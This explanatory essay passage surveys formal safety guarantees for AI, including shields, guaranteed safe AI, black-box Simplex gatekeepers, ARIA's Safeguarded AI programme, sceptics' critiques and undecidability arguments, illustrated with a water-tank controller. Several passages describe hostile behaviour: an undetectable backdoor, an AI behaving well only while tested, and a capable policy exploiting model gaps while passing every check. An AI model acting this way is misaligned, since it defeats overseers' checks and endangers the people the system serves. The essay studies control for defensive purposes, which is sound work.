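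Deliberate failures are even harder to find. An attacker can give a neural network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. An AI might also recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.

A larger version of the water tank shows how hard it can be to find a fault by testing. The tank holds 100 litres, and its level must stay between 10 and 90. Each minute customers draw a whole number of litres from 0 to 5, and the policy orders from 0 to 10 litres, which arrive a minute later. Suppose the policy runs the tank perfectly until customers draw one particular ten-minute sequence of amounts, and then orders 10 litres every minute until the level passes 90. If all 6¹⁰ possible sequences, about 60 million, are equally likely, a year-long test has less than a 1 per cent chance of including that one.

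RESI, a nonprofit research institute whose founders come partly from cryptography, also holds that testing and red-teaming are crucial for finding failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because bridge engineers had many collapses to learn from.

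### Proofs from an untrusted source

A proof covers every case that the model allows, even a one-in-60-million sequence, but proofs about complicated systems take a lot of work to write. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose letting an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, but never the program that checks the proof. They argue that this is safe because the AI's motives don't affect whether a proof is valid, and checking a proof is quick and mechanical, even though finding one means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length. The checker for Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

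For the tank, an AI might propose the following controller. Add the current level to the inflow already on its way. If the sum is below 50, order 5 litres, and otherwise order nothing. As its proof, the AI offers the claim that this sum always stays between 15 and 90. If the tank starts with a safe level and a sum in that range, a checker has to confirm three things:

1. If the sum is between 15 and 90, the next level is between 10 and 90, because customers draw at most 5 litres before the next reading.
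2. If the sum is below 50, the order adds 5 and customers take at most 5, so the new sum is no lower than the old one and no higher than 54.
3. If the sum is 50 or more, nothing is added and customers take at most 5, so the new sum is between 45 and 90.

The claim therefore stays true forever, and so does the safety requirement. An object like this, which is hard to find but easy to check, is called a certificate. The AI may have tried thousands of rules and claims before it found a pair that fits, but the checker needs only these three steps. A correct checker would reject the policy with the hidden trigger, because once triggered, the policy adds at least 5 litres a minute more than customers can draw, so the statement that it is safe is false and has no valid proof.

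Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only route to AI that people can control with certainty. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a powerful hostile AI may well find it. This is right for a finite system with an exact description, where one could in principle check every state. But it shows only that a safe system has a proof of safety, and the shortest such proof may be too long to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues make a weaker claim. They recommend a portfolio of methods that includes testing, and accept that researchers might reach comparable guarantees by extracting an interpretable policy from a neural network and proving that policy safe.

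### Model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The first two play the same roles as a shield's model and specification. The verifier establishes how well the AI meets the specification in the world model.

In the formal version, a world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes. For each policy π and model m, a specification φ gives a score φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if it lies in a permitted range. The paper proposes that society set that range by collective deliberation, much as regulators set acceptable accident rates for nuclear plants.

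The model returns a set of distributions so that it can represent two kinds of uncertainty. A single distribution is enough when the probabilities are known, as with a pump that has a 1 per cent chance of failing this year. The set is for cases where nobody knows the probabilities, such as how much the tank's customers will draw between 0 and 5 litres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in this second way. The model then covers what people might do without predicting what they will do, which makes it a sound overapproximation, like the model a shield uses.

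The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest grades | Middle grades | Highest grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, or a learned black-box simulator | Causal models written with AI's help, with or without a full human audit | A proved abstraction of the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
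| Specification (0 to 7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or plain text that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties, formal rules that use learned concepts, or AI-written rules that people audit | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety, or everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | None, or various kinds of testing | Automated searches that would cover every case if they ran for ever | A known limit on what the search has missed, a sound bound on the risk, or a proof short enough for people to read |

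One system can mix grades, for instance using a very strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. The tank controller's proof is of the highest grade, but its specification is only level 3, a hand-written rule for one limited property.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but their definition of "guaranteed safe" also allows an "asymptotic guarantee", an estimate of the risk that would become correct given unlimited computing time. Without a known rate of convergence, it is hard to tell how far off the estimate may be when the computation stops. A system could therefore be called "guaranteed safe" based only on such an estimate.

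The paper also answers the objection that the world is too complex to model. One reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a vaguer model gives a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. Another is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a fairly predictable world. The third is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third reply is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker because an attacker has to predict only one route to success, while the model has to cover them all.

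### From proposal to deployment

In the full architecture, the proof is one of several layers. People first agree on a model and a specification, with AI assistants drafting parts of both. The AI then proposes a controller and a certificate. If the certificate fails the check, the controller doesn't run, and the AI can try again.

If the certificate passes, the operators can let the controller run for a limited time before requiring a new verification. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a shorter period is easier to verify and gives the model less time to be wrong. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and one step per minute, that lower bound is 94 per cent for an hour and 37 per cent for 1,000 minutes, or just under 17 hours. Renewing the controller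 every hour would not improve the second figure unless a person or an automated process corrected the model between runs.

A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. Suppose customers draw 7 litres from the tank in one minute. This does no harm, because the sum of level and inflow is normally between 45 and 54. But the model's maximum is 5, so the certificate no longer applies. The system then disables the AI's controller and switches to a backup that relies on weaker assumptions.

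For the tank, the backup could order 10 litres whenever the sum is below 50, and nothing otherwise. The same kind of three-step check shows that this rule works for any draw of up to 10 litres a minute, as long as the sum is at least 20 when the backup takes over. After a draw of up to 10 litres in normal running, the sum is still at least 40, so the handover works for moderate surprises. But a burst pipe that takes 60 litres in one minute would empty the tank before any monitor could react.

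### Keeping a way back open

A controller proven safe for only one hour might end that hour in a state from which no backup could save the tank. In a classical Simplex design, engineers deal with this by proving in advance which states the backup controller can handle. This proof is often the hardest part of the job, and Hobbs and colleagues report that designers disagree about whether the backup needs verifying at all.

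Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show how to manage without a verified backup. Their design puts a decision module between the controllers and the physical system. The module always holds a stored plan, which is a list of commands that it has already checked. Every step then goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller, here the learned policy, proposes a command.
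2. The backup controller writes a new plan that starts with this command and continues with commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks whether the new plan is permanently safe. This means that the system stays within its limits while it follows the plan and then repeats the last command for ever, whatever disturbances the model allows.
4. If the new plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
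5. The decision module carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

The safety proof is a short induction. The decision module replaces a permanently safe plan only with another permanently safe plan, so if the system starts with one, it always has one that works from the current state. The proof holds even if both controllers produce nonsense or crash, as long as the decision module keeps running.

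The check can be short because each plan ends in a state that stays safe. Suppose the tank's operators can also close the outlet to customers. The backup's plan is to place the policy's order now, then order nothing and keep the outlet closed from the next minute on. The decision module needs to check only two minutes ahead. The coming draw must leave at least 10 litres in the tank, and the level, inflow and new order must total no more than 90. After that the level cannot change, so the tank stays safe indefinitely. If the level and inflow total 84 litres, the module accepts an order of 6. It rejects an order of 10 and follows the stored plan, which closes the outlet until the policy proposes an acceptable order.

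The gatekeeper therefore needs a proof only that the next command still allows a return to safety, not a proof about everything the policy will do. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, uses this design to argue that guarantees over short periods would be very useful. The argument depends on having a suitable place to stop. If the outlet cannot close, no fixed command is safe forever, because nobody knows how much customers will draw, so the plan would have to end with a verified rule instead. Cars and aircraft have suitable places to stop, but stopping a power grid causes a blackout.

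Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Analysis of ACAS Xu had mostly covered encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the backup alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near-collision. With the decision module, which enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. The fifteen aircraft fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

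The module also interfered less. With four aircraft, the original system was safe but kept them 5,342 feet apart, while the decision module let them pass at 1,600 feet and so stay closer to their intended routes. The module checked these plans by simulating them without disturbances, so the results apply to aircraft that fly as the simulator predicts. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans and every robot still reached its target. That test allowed for sensor errors and disturbances, and a laptop computed the robots' possible positions in about two milliseconds.

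### Which AI and which tasks

Ammann recommends the approach for AI systems that are too dangerous for people to deal with directly because they might manipulate their users, copy themselves to other computers or improve themselves without help. She does not present it as a solution to every risk from AI, and she excludes systems capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. That limit follows from the method, because a proof about a model does not cover effects that the model's builders did not know were possible.

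Within this range, the aim is to contain the AI and still get useful work out of it, without changing its goals. She thinks the approach suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development. She considers it unsuitable for tasks that depend on what particular individuals do, and also for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be formally specified. Each application would be narrow, but she expects the same workflow to produce many of them.

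Some of her co-authors have a good deal more in mind. The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* include a household robot, a medical adviser and an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate. Tegmark and Omohundro want the machines that matter most to act only on commands that come with a proof. Their examples include nuclear weapons, the chips that run AI and DNA synthesisers, though the last is disputed. They also expect that most powerful AI in use would eventually be conventional code with a proof attached, which other AI systems would produce by translating what neural networks had learned. Ammann's version is easier to defend because it requires models only where engineers already have reasonable ones. It also leaves out the assistants and general agents through which most people use AI.

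### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build a gatekeeper has been a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. The agency wanted quantitative guarantees for AI like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. Ammann has since succeeded him, and the programme has shifted towards verification tools and cybersecurity.

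The original design divided the work into three areas. In one, mathematicians and programmers would create a language for writing models, specifications and certificates, and a checker for the certificates. Teams in different fields would share the language, so that a model of an epidemic could feed into a model of the power grid when a lockdown changed the demand for electricity. A specification could, for example, limit the probability that the AI's controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

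A single secure organisation would do the machine learning. It would adapt the most capable general models to help experts write the world models, to search for proofs, and to train specialised neural networks that are easy to verify. These networks would be guaranteed for a limited period, with a backup policy for situations in which verification fails. Dalrymple lists black-box Simplex and probabilistic shields among the possible techniques. He wanted this work kept secret, because a recipe for making AI satisfy any specification would also help people who have harmful specifications.

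The third area was applications. A suitable problem had to be well understood in principle and not so sensitive to its starting conditions that prediction is hopeless. It also needed an existing method to compare against, and a lack of trust had to be holding back automation. The candidates included balancing electricity supply, managing stocks, planning clinical trials and predicting the weather, although weather is the textbook case of sensitivity to starting conditions. The programme would count as a success if a safeguarded system outperformed existing operations and was more robust in at least one narrow domain.

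Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would change how governments and companies approach AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they have reason to agree to use very powerful AI only behind such safeguards if the research takes less than about 15 years and delivers more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. A certificate would support such an agreement because each party could check it without trusting the others. Both thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, and he offers them as plausible rather than measured.

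### How this differs from ordinary shielding

A shielded policy can satisfy the definition of guaranteed safe AI, and the theorem behind shields holds for hostile policies too. Unlike shielding, the gatekeeper proposal assumes that the policy may really be hostile and very capable, and it would use AI to help write the model and the proof.

A badly trained policy finds a gap in the model only by accident, but a capable hostile one may search for it. If the tank's customers occasionally draw 8 litres and the policy has learned what makes them do so, it can arrange a large draw when the tank is nearly empty, while every order it gives passes the check. Shield researchers also have to worry about how accurate their models are, but they do not usually assume that something is searching for the errors.

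AI can safely help with the proof if the checker is sound, but the checker doesn't test whether the model is accurate. If an AI assistant writes that customers draw at most 5 litres when the records show 8, the proof will be valid but the tank will be unsafe. Dalrymple therefore requires teams of people to audit the models, in a language they can read. Ammann would use only narrow AI systems as modelling assistants, and would not fully automate the modelling. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, again with AI's help. An ordinary shield depends on its model just as much, but its designers usually write the model themselves.

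*Containment Verification* (2026) uses Dafny, a program-verification tool, to prove that the software around an AI agent stays within its rules whatever action the agent attempts. People don't have to trust the AI model, its training, its prompts or the way it chooses actions, but they do have to trust the rules, Dafny, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface the proof describes. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof, which anyone could check, to an agent's important actions. This can prove that an action satisfies the rule as written, but not that the rule captures what people mean by safety.

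## The case against relying on formal guarantees

Sceptics think the most serious dangers lie in the gaps between a rule and what people mean by safety, and between a model and the world. They accept the proofs but doubt that the provable part of a safety case covers the risks that make people want one. Two of the best-known sceptics still see value in formal verification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, considers it an important part of a mixed portfolio. Andrew Dickson, who published a long critique of the gatekeeper proposals in 2024, expects it to make cars and drones safer. Both oppose relying on it for a guarantee against catastrophe from powerful AI.

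### Proofs about symbols

Dickson describes a series of obstacles, each of which would remain even if researchers overcame the one before it. The first is that a proof applies to a system of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to establish that faults in the landing software's own code would not cause it to fail. The result did not cover the physics of the landing, or even a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer running the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent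 to about 40. Similarly, the proofs for the aircraft safety controller of Kouskoulas and colleagues did not cover very noisy tracking data.

Dickson doubts that anyone could model the gravest threats, even with a complete set of physical rules. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. He thinks misinformation would be even harder to model, because the effect of a chatbot's answer depends on where the reader posts it and who believes it.

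A model also needs data about its starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had to correct its errors by hand. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson expects AI to help with finding proofs but much less with modelling and measurement. Human experts have spent millions of hours on those problems, so he thinks AI at the level of a human expert would not transform them. A superintelligence might, but by then the protection would come too late. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he gives little reason to think that billions of hours of expert-level work would not be enough, and AI could supply those hours long before it surpassed every human expert.

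He also points out that anyone who receives a proof about a machine still has to confirm that it describes the machine in front of them. That takes intensive physical inspection, which AI companies may not accept.

The virus example only partly applies to the proposal it criticises. Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark proposed DNA synthesisers that act only when given a proof, replied that a biosafety board, not a machine, would judge which sequences are harmless and list them as permitted. The proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. That is far easier to prove, but it also supports Dickson's general point, because the proof would not cover the board's biological judgement. Nora Ammann answers his demand for exact prediction by saying that a model can be vague as long as it leaves out nothing that could happen.

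### Feasible in one place, needed in another

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, separates four things that people tend to conflate: the property they want, the specification meant to ensure it, the program that implements the specification, and reality. Each step from one to the next can go wrong. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 post that recommends verified software for critical infrastructure, makes the same point that a proof of correctness shows that the program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

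Hatfield-Dodds therefore thinks that the builders of a gatekeeper's world model still have to convince everyone else that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

He also considers the weights of large neural networks, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, far beyond what verification tools can handle. One difficulty is that the simplest way to bound a program's output, carrying a range of values through each operation, can overestimate the range. If x lies between 0 and 1, this method bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Over billions of operations, the overestimate can grow until the bound excludes nothing. Omohundro answers that a gatekeeper only needs to bound the plan or program that the network produces, not the network itself. This answers the objection, but it makes the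 guarantee depend entirely on the world model again.

Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest criticism is that advocates argue for the feasibility and the importance of guarantees by talking about different systems. They describe guarantees as feasible in closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but as important for current or near-future AI in general, for which ordinary testing is supposedly inadequate. He admits that these claims often come from different people, but a reader who accepts both may come to believe that somebody has a feasible plan for guaranteeing the safety of general AI.

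The two claims are consistent in Ammann's version, which would use a dangerous AI only in closed domains such as power grids. One critic asked her what fraction of economically valuable work such domains cover. The fraction matters because a company that confines its AI to verifiable tasks has to compete with companies that don't.

Hatfield-Dodds expects the confined systems to be outcompeted, because he doubts that explicit, verified software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He therefore expects some unverified AI to remain in use, and somebody will have to deal with its risks. He also considers it unstable to build AI only as a tool, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action, written as commands for a robot. A gatekeeper in front of the robot would still check those commands, so this objection applies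 more to the hope that people will refrain from building agents than to the gatekeeper.

### The request for a demonstration

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted and declined an offer to co-author it. He has called the programme vaporware, meaning a product that is announced but never delivered, and said that it would take a working demonstration, not more papers, to persuade him.

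One advocate replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was funding projects that would serve as tests. That was a fair answer at the time, but by December 2026 the paper was two and a half years old and ARIA had changed the programme's direction.

Advocates' results so far are mostly in software. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could write code together with a proof that it met its specification in 82 per cent of test tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. His team was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours such work but does not accept it as a substitute for making AI itself safe. The work shows that a program can be proved to meet its specification, which he never disputed.

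Hatfield-Dodds has also bet money on his view. *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists fourteen projects that would advance the programme. One is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can open it by mechanical picking. A lock is a good test case because it is small and purely mechanical, yet proving it secure requires every part of the method: a physical model, a definition of picking, a proof, and a manufactured object that matches the design. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when a lockpicker tested the lock.

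Omohundro declined to bet, but a *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* co-author accepted. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000. He wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has made at least three locks to a public design that is formally verified to rule out picking and allows at least a thousand different secure keys. If such locks exist, he wins if experts pick one by the end of 2027 and loses if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, both sides give half their stakes to charity.

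His opponent did not concede, but later put the chance of winning below 10 per cent because no relevant project combining software and physical hardware had started in the previous six months. At these odds the bet breaks even at about 9 per cent, so by then it was barely worth having. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built a lock, the result will be evidence about how much effort the programme attracts for physical systems, but little evidence about whether a provably unpickable lock is possible.

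### The argument from the halting problem

Some sceptics go further and argue that mathematics rules out containing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program and input. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that runs it on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

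Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that somebody has a procedure Harm(R, D), which always correctly determines whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D. They then take any program T with any input I and build a new program, HaltHarm, which works as follows:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. If T stops, it carries out an action that harms people.

HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I. Applying Harm to it would therefore determine whether T stops on I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

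This result concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, the state of the world can supply any input, and the machine can perform at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which they define as blocking the machine when it would do harm and allowing it to run otherwise. They acknowledge that formal verification avoids the difficulty by restricting the programs and inputs, as engineers have done for train scheduling. But they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not do its job under such restrictions.

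Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) answered within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but points out that engineers only have to judge the particular program they are building, not arbitrary programs, and can design it to be easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. An AI could also be far more capable than people without running arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. CSER adds that a program's behaviour may still be too complicated to predict in practice.

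de Melo (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, with three co-authors, draws a similar lesson and recommends building AI on architectures that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this helps only with one fixed system at a time. A fixed, finite system can in principle be checked, though the check may take impractically long. But if the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe version will produce another safe version. Nor does he think a second AI could solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need a supervisor of its own.

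### Why a shield escapes, and what it pays

None of these theorems applies to a shield, because a shield does not predict what the policy will do. For example, the small water tank, with safe levels from 1 to 9 and orders of 0 or 2 units, could be run by a policy modelled on HaltHarm. At each step, the policy simulates one more step of some program T and places a sensible order. If T ever stops, the policy orders 2 units at every step from then on, which would eventually overflow the tank if customers stopped drawing water. No general method can determine whether such a policy will ever become harmful.

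The shield doesn't have to determine whether T will stop. Its model has 18 states and two possible orders, so 36 checks cover everything the policy could attempt. In state (6,2), where the level is 6 and 2 units are on the way, the shield permits only an order of 0, regardless of whether T has stopped or ever will. The proof would hold even if the policy rewrote itself after every step, as long as it couldn't rewrite the shield.

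A gatekeeper that requires a proof about a whole program is closer to the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues describe. But their procedure must give the right answer for every program, while a gatekeeper may reject any program that lacks a proof, so its errors can be limited to rejecting harmless programs. For example, if T never stops but nobody can prove it, the gatekeeper rejects the policy built on T even though that policy is harmless.

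Gumbau Mezquita counts the rejection of a harmless program as a failure of trust in the checker, but that conclusion goes further than his mathematics. For a safety layer, such a rejection is a loss whose size depends on what the program would have been worth. He is right that the loss is real. He describes a shielded AI as unable to make any decision that the shield's language cannot express, and an AI that must supply proofs as unable to take any safe action whose proof is too complex.

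The tank example shows how quickly a policy's freedom can shrink as engineers allow for larger draws. When customers draw at most 1 unit per step, the winning region has 15 states, and the policy has a free choice in ten of them. If the engineers cannot rule out a draw of 2 units, the region still has 14 states, but the policy has a free choice in only six. If they cannot rule out 3 units, the winning region is empty, because customers could keep taking more than the pipe delivers. The policy loses this freedom because of what the engineers do not know, even if the real customers have never drawn more than 1 unit. Engineers know much less about the effects of a general agent's actions than about a tank.

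### What a runtime monitor can enforce

A related limit from computer security applies even to a monitor that makes no mistakes. In 2000, Fred Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program as it runs and stop it just before a forbidden step. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show up in a finite record of the run. Such a monitor observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It also observes only the past, so it cannot allow a violation that a later step might make up for.

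This excludes liveness properties, such as the drone's eventual arrival, and rules that compare one run with another. For example, "the agent's messages reveal nothing about the password" means that the messages would have been the same with a different password, which can't be checked from a single run. A rule against manipulating people may also require a comparison, if manipulation depends on what the person would otherwise have decided. Dalrymple's suggested limit on injuries to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing requires one too. A gatekeeper could only apply that limit by using its model to calculate what would have happened without the AI's actions. A monitor can often enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on sending any message after reading the password, but this also blocks many harmless messages.

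Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied more powerful monitors, which they called edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress a step or insert one of its own, much as a post-shield replaces an order, but it must leave acceptable runs essentially unchanged. Suppose an agent may take goods from a warehouse only if it eventually pays for them. No finite record violates this rule, since the payment may still come, so Schneider's monitors cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back the request for goods until the agent pays and then releasing both. In general, edit automata can enforce roughly those rules under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable.

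Delaying an action works only if the system can tolerate the delay. Customers keep drawing water from the tank while a monitor delays an order, and in state (1,0) neither stopping the policy nor editing its orders can guarantee that the tank won't run dry. A rule that is enforceable on a program may therefore be unenforceable on a physical system, where the controller also needs a winning region.

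### Where the three positions part

Shield-builders, gatekeeper advocates and sceptics mostly accept these theorems but disagree on six questions of fact. Can synthesis scale to models of the systems people want to protect? When no controller can meet a specification, can engineers weaken the requirement or strengthen the assumptions and still have a useful guarantee? How often do real systems do something that their models exclude, especially when a capable AI is looking for such cases? Can anyone formally specify the harms that matter most, such as manipulation or the misuse of biology? Can a powerful AI affect the world without going through the safety layer? And can AI produce the models and proofs that people have no time to write, without people having to take that AI on trust as well?

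## Whether synthesis can scale to large systems

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of the model's graph. But adding one component to a system usually multiplies the size of that graph, so a few additions can make the game too large to solve in practice.

The small water tank has 18 states. A site with n such tanks has 18ⁿ states, because each tank can be in any of its states independently of the others. Five tanks have 1.9 million states and eight have 11 billion, a growth that engineers call state explosion. The number of transitions grows even faster. One tank has 72 transitions, since each of the 18 states allows two orders and two demands, so eight tanks have 72⁸, or about 720 trillion. A computer that checks a billion transitions per second would need more than eight days for eight tanks and almost 120 years for ten.

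### Worst cases

Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of a problem's description. A description of eight tanks is only about eight times as long as a description of one, so even a plain safety game takes exponential time by this measure. This is unavoidable in the worst case, because a simple program can translate any problem solvable in exponential time into a safety game of this kind, and some of those problems have no faster solution.

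A rich specification can add a second exponential. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from linear temporal logic, the usual language for specifications, takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. For example, suppose the tank's operators send the controller ten-bit messages, and it must later report correctly whether a given message has already arrived. A short formula can express this requirement, but the controller must record which of the 1,024 possible messages have arrived. It therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of messages, or more than 10³⁰⁸ states.

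Most shields need far less memory. Keeping the level between 1 and 9 requires no memory beyond the current state, and the three-second valve rule in Alshiekh and colleagues' hot-water tank example needs only a small counter.

For requirements that go beyond safety, engineers can often use a restricted logic called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification combines step-by-step rules with a requirement that if certain things keep happening in the environment, certain other things must keep happening in the system. For the tank, it might require that the level keeps returning to 5 if customers keep pausing. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that synthesis from such specifications takes polynomial time in the number of states. With Roderick Bloem and Barbara Jobstmann, they later used the method to produce a controller that shares out access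 to an industrial hardware bus. GR(1) avoids the second exponential but not the first, so eight tanks still have 11 billion states.

Supervisory control has the same difficulty. Kurt Rohloff and Stéphane Lafortune proved in 2005 that when a plant has several interacting components, deciding whether a suitable supervisor exists is PSPACE-complete. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible, but finding one would show that P equals NP.

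Limited sensors make synthesis harder to scale, because a shield that can't determine the system's state has to track every state the system might be in. With no gauge, the tank's possible levels could form any of 511 non-empty sets. If the pending inflow is known, that makes 1,022 situations to consider, up from 18. A crude gauge that reads "low" for levels 1 to 3, "middle" for 4 to 6 and "high" for 7 to 9 reduces this to at most 42. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) explain in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that the number of sets of possible states can grow exponentially with the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of components.

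To guarantee that no accident will happen, the shield needs to know only which states are possible. If the specification instead limits the probability of an accident over unlimited time, the shield also has to track how likely each state is. No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind.

Practical specifications are often much easier than the worst case. Developers compare synthesis tools at an annual competition, SYNTCOMP. In 2024, SemML won the tracks for deciding whether specifications in linear temporal logic are realizable, which Strix had dominated for years. SemML builds the game piece by piece and uses machine learning to choose which piece to explore next. A bad choice slows SemML down but can't make its answer wrong.

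### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted a well-known conjecture about how hard some of these problems are. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

The conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns the problem 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each requiring at least one of three variables or their negations to hold. An algorithm must decide whether some assignment satisfies the whole list. The hypothesis was that every such algorithm needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ for n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Many synthesis and verification tools pass similar problems to a program called a SAT solver, so a faster algorithm might seem to help them.

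In practice the gain is negligible. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

n log log n / √(log n)

If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for 65,536 variables is exactly n, so the algorithm is no better than trying every assignment. The exponent falls to n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use.

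The doubly exponential lower bound for synthesis follows from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965 and does not depend on the hypothesis. By that theorem, some problems solvable in doubly exponential time cannot be solved much faster. The refutation removes support only from results that assumed the hypothesis, such as a lower bound on the time needed to find a large group of mutually connected points in a graph.

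### Smaller models

Engineers can often make a model much smaller by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best current shields can handle environments with billions of states. They cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, in which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) shielded a learner playing *Pac-Man*. The player has to eat every dot in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The full game has about 10⁵⁰ states, because each dot is either present or gone and so doubles the count. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the shield's model omits them and has about 10¹² states.

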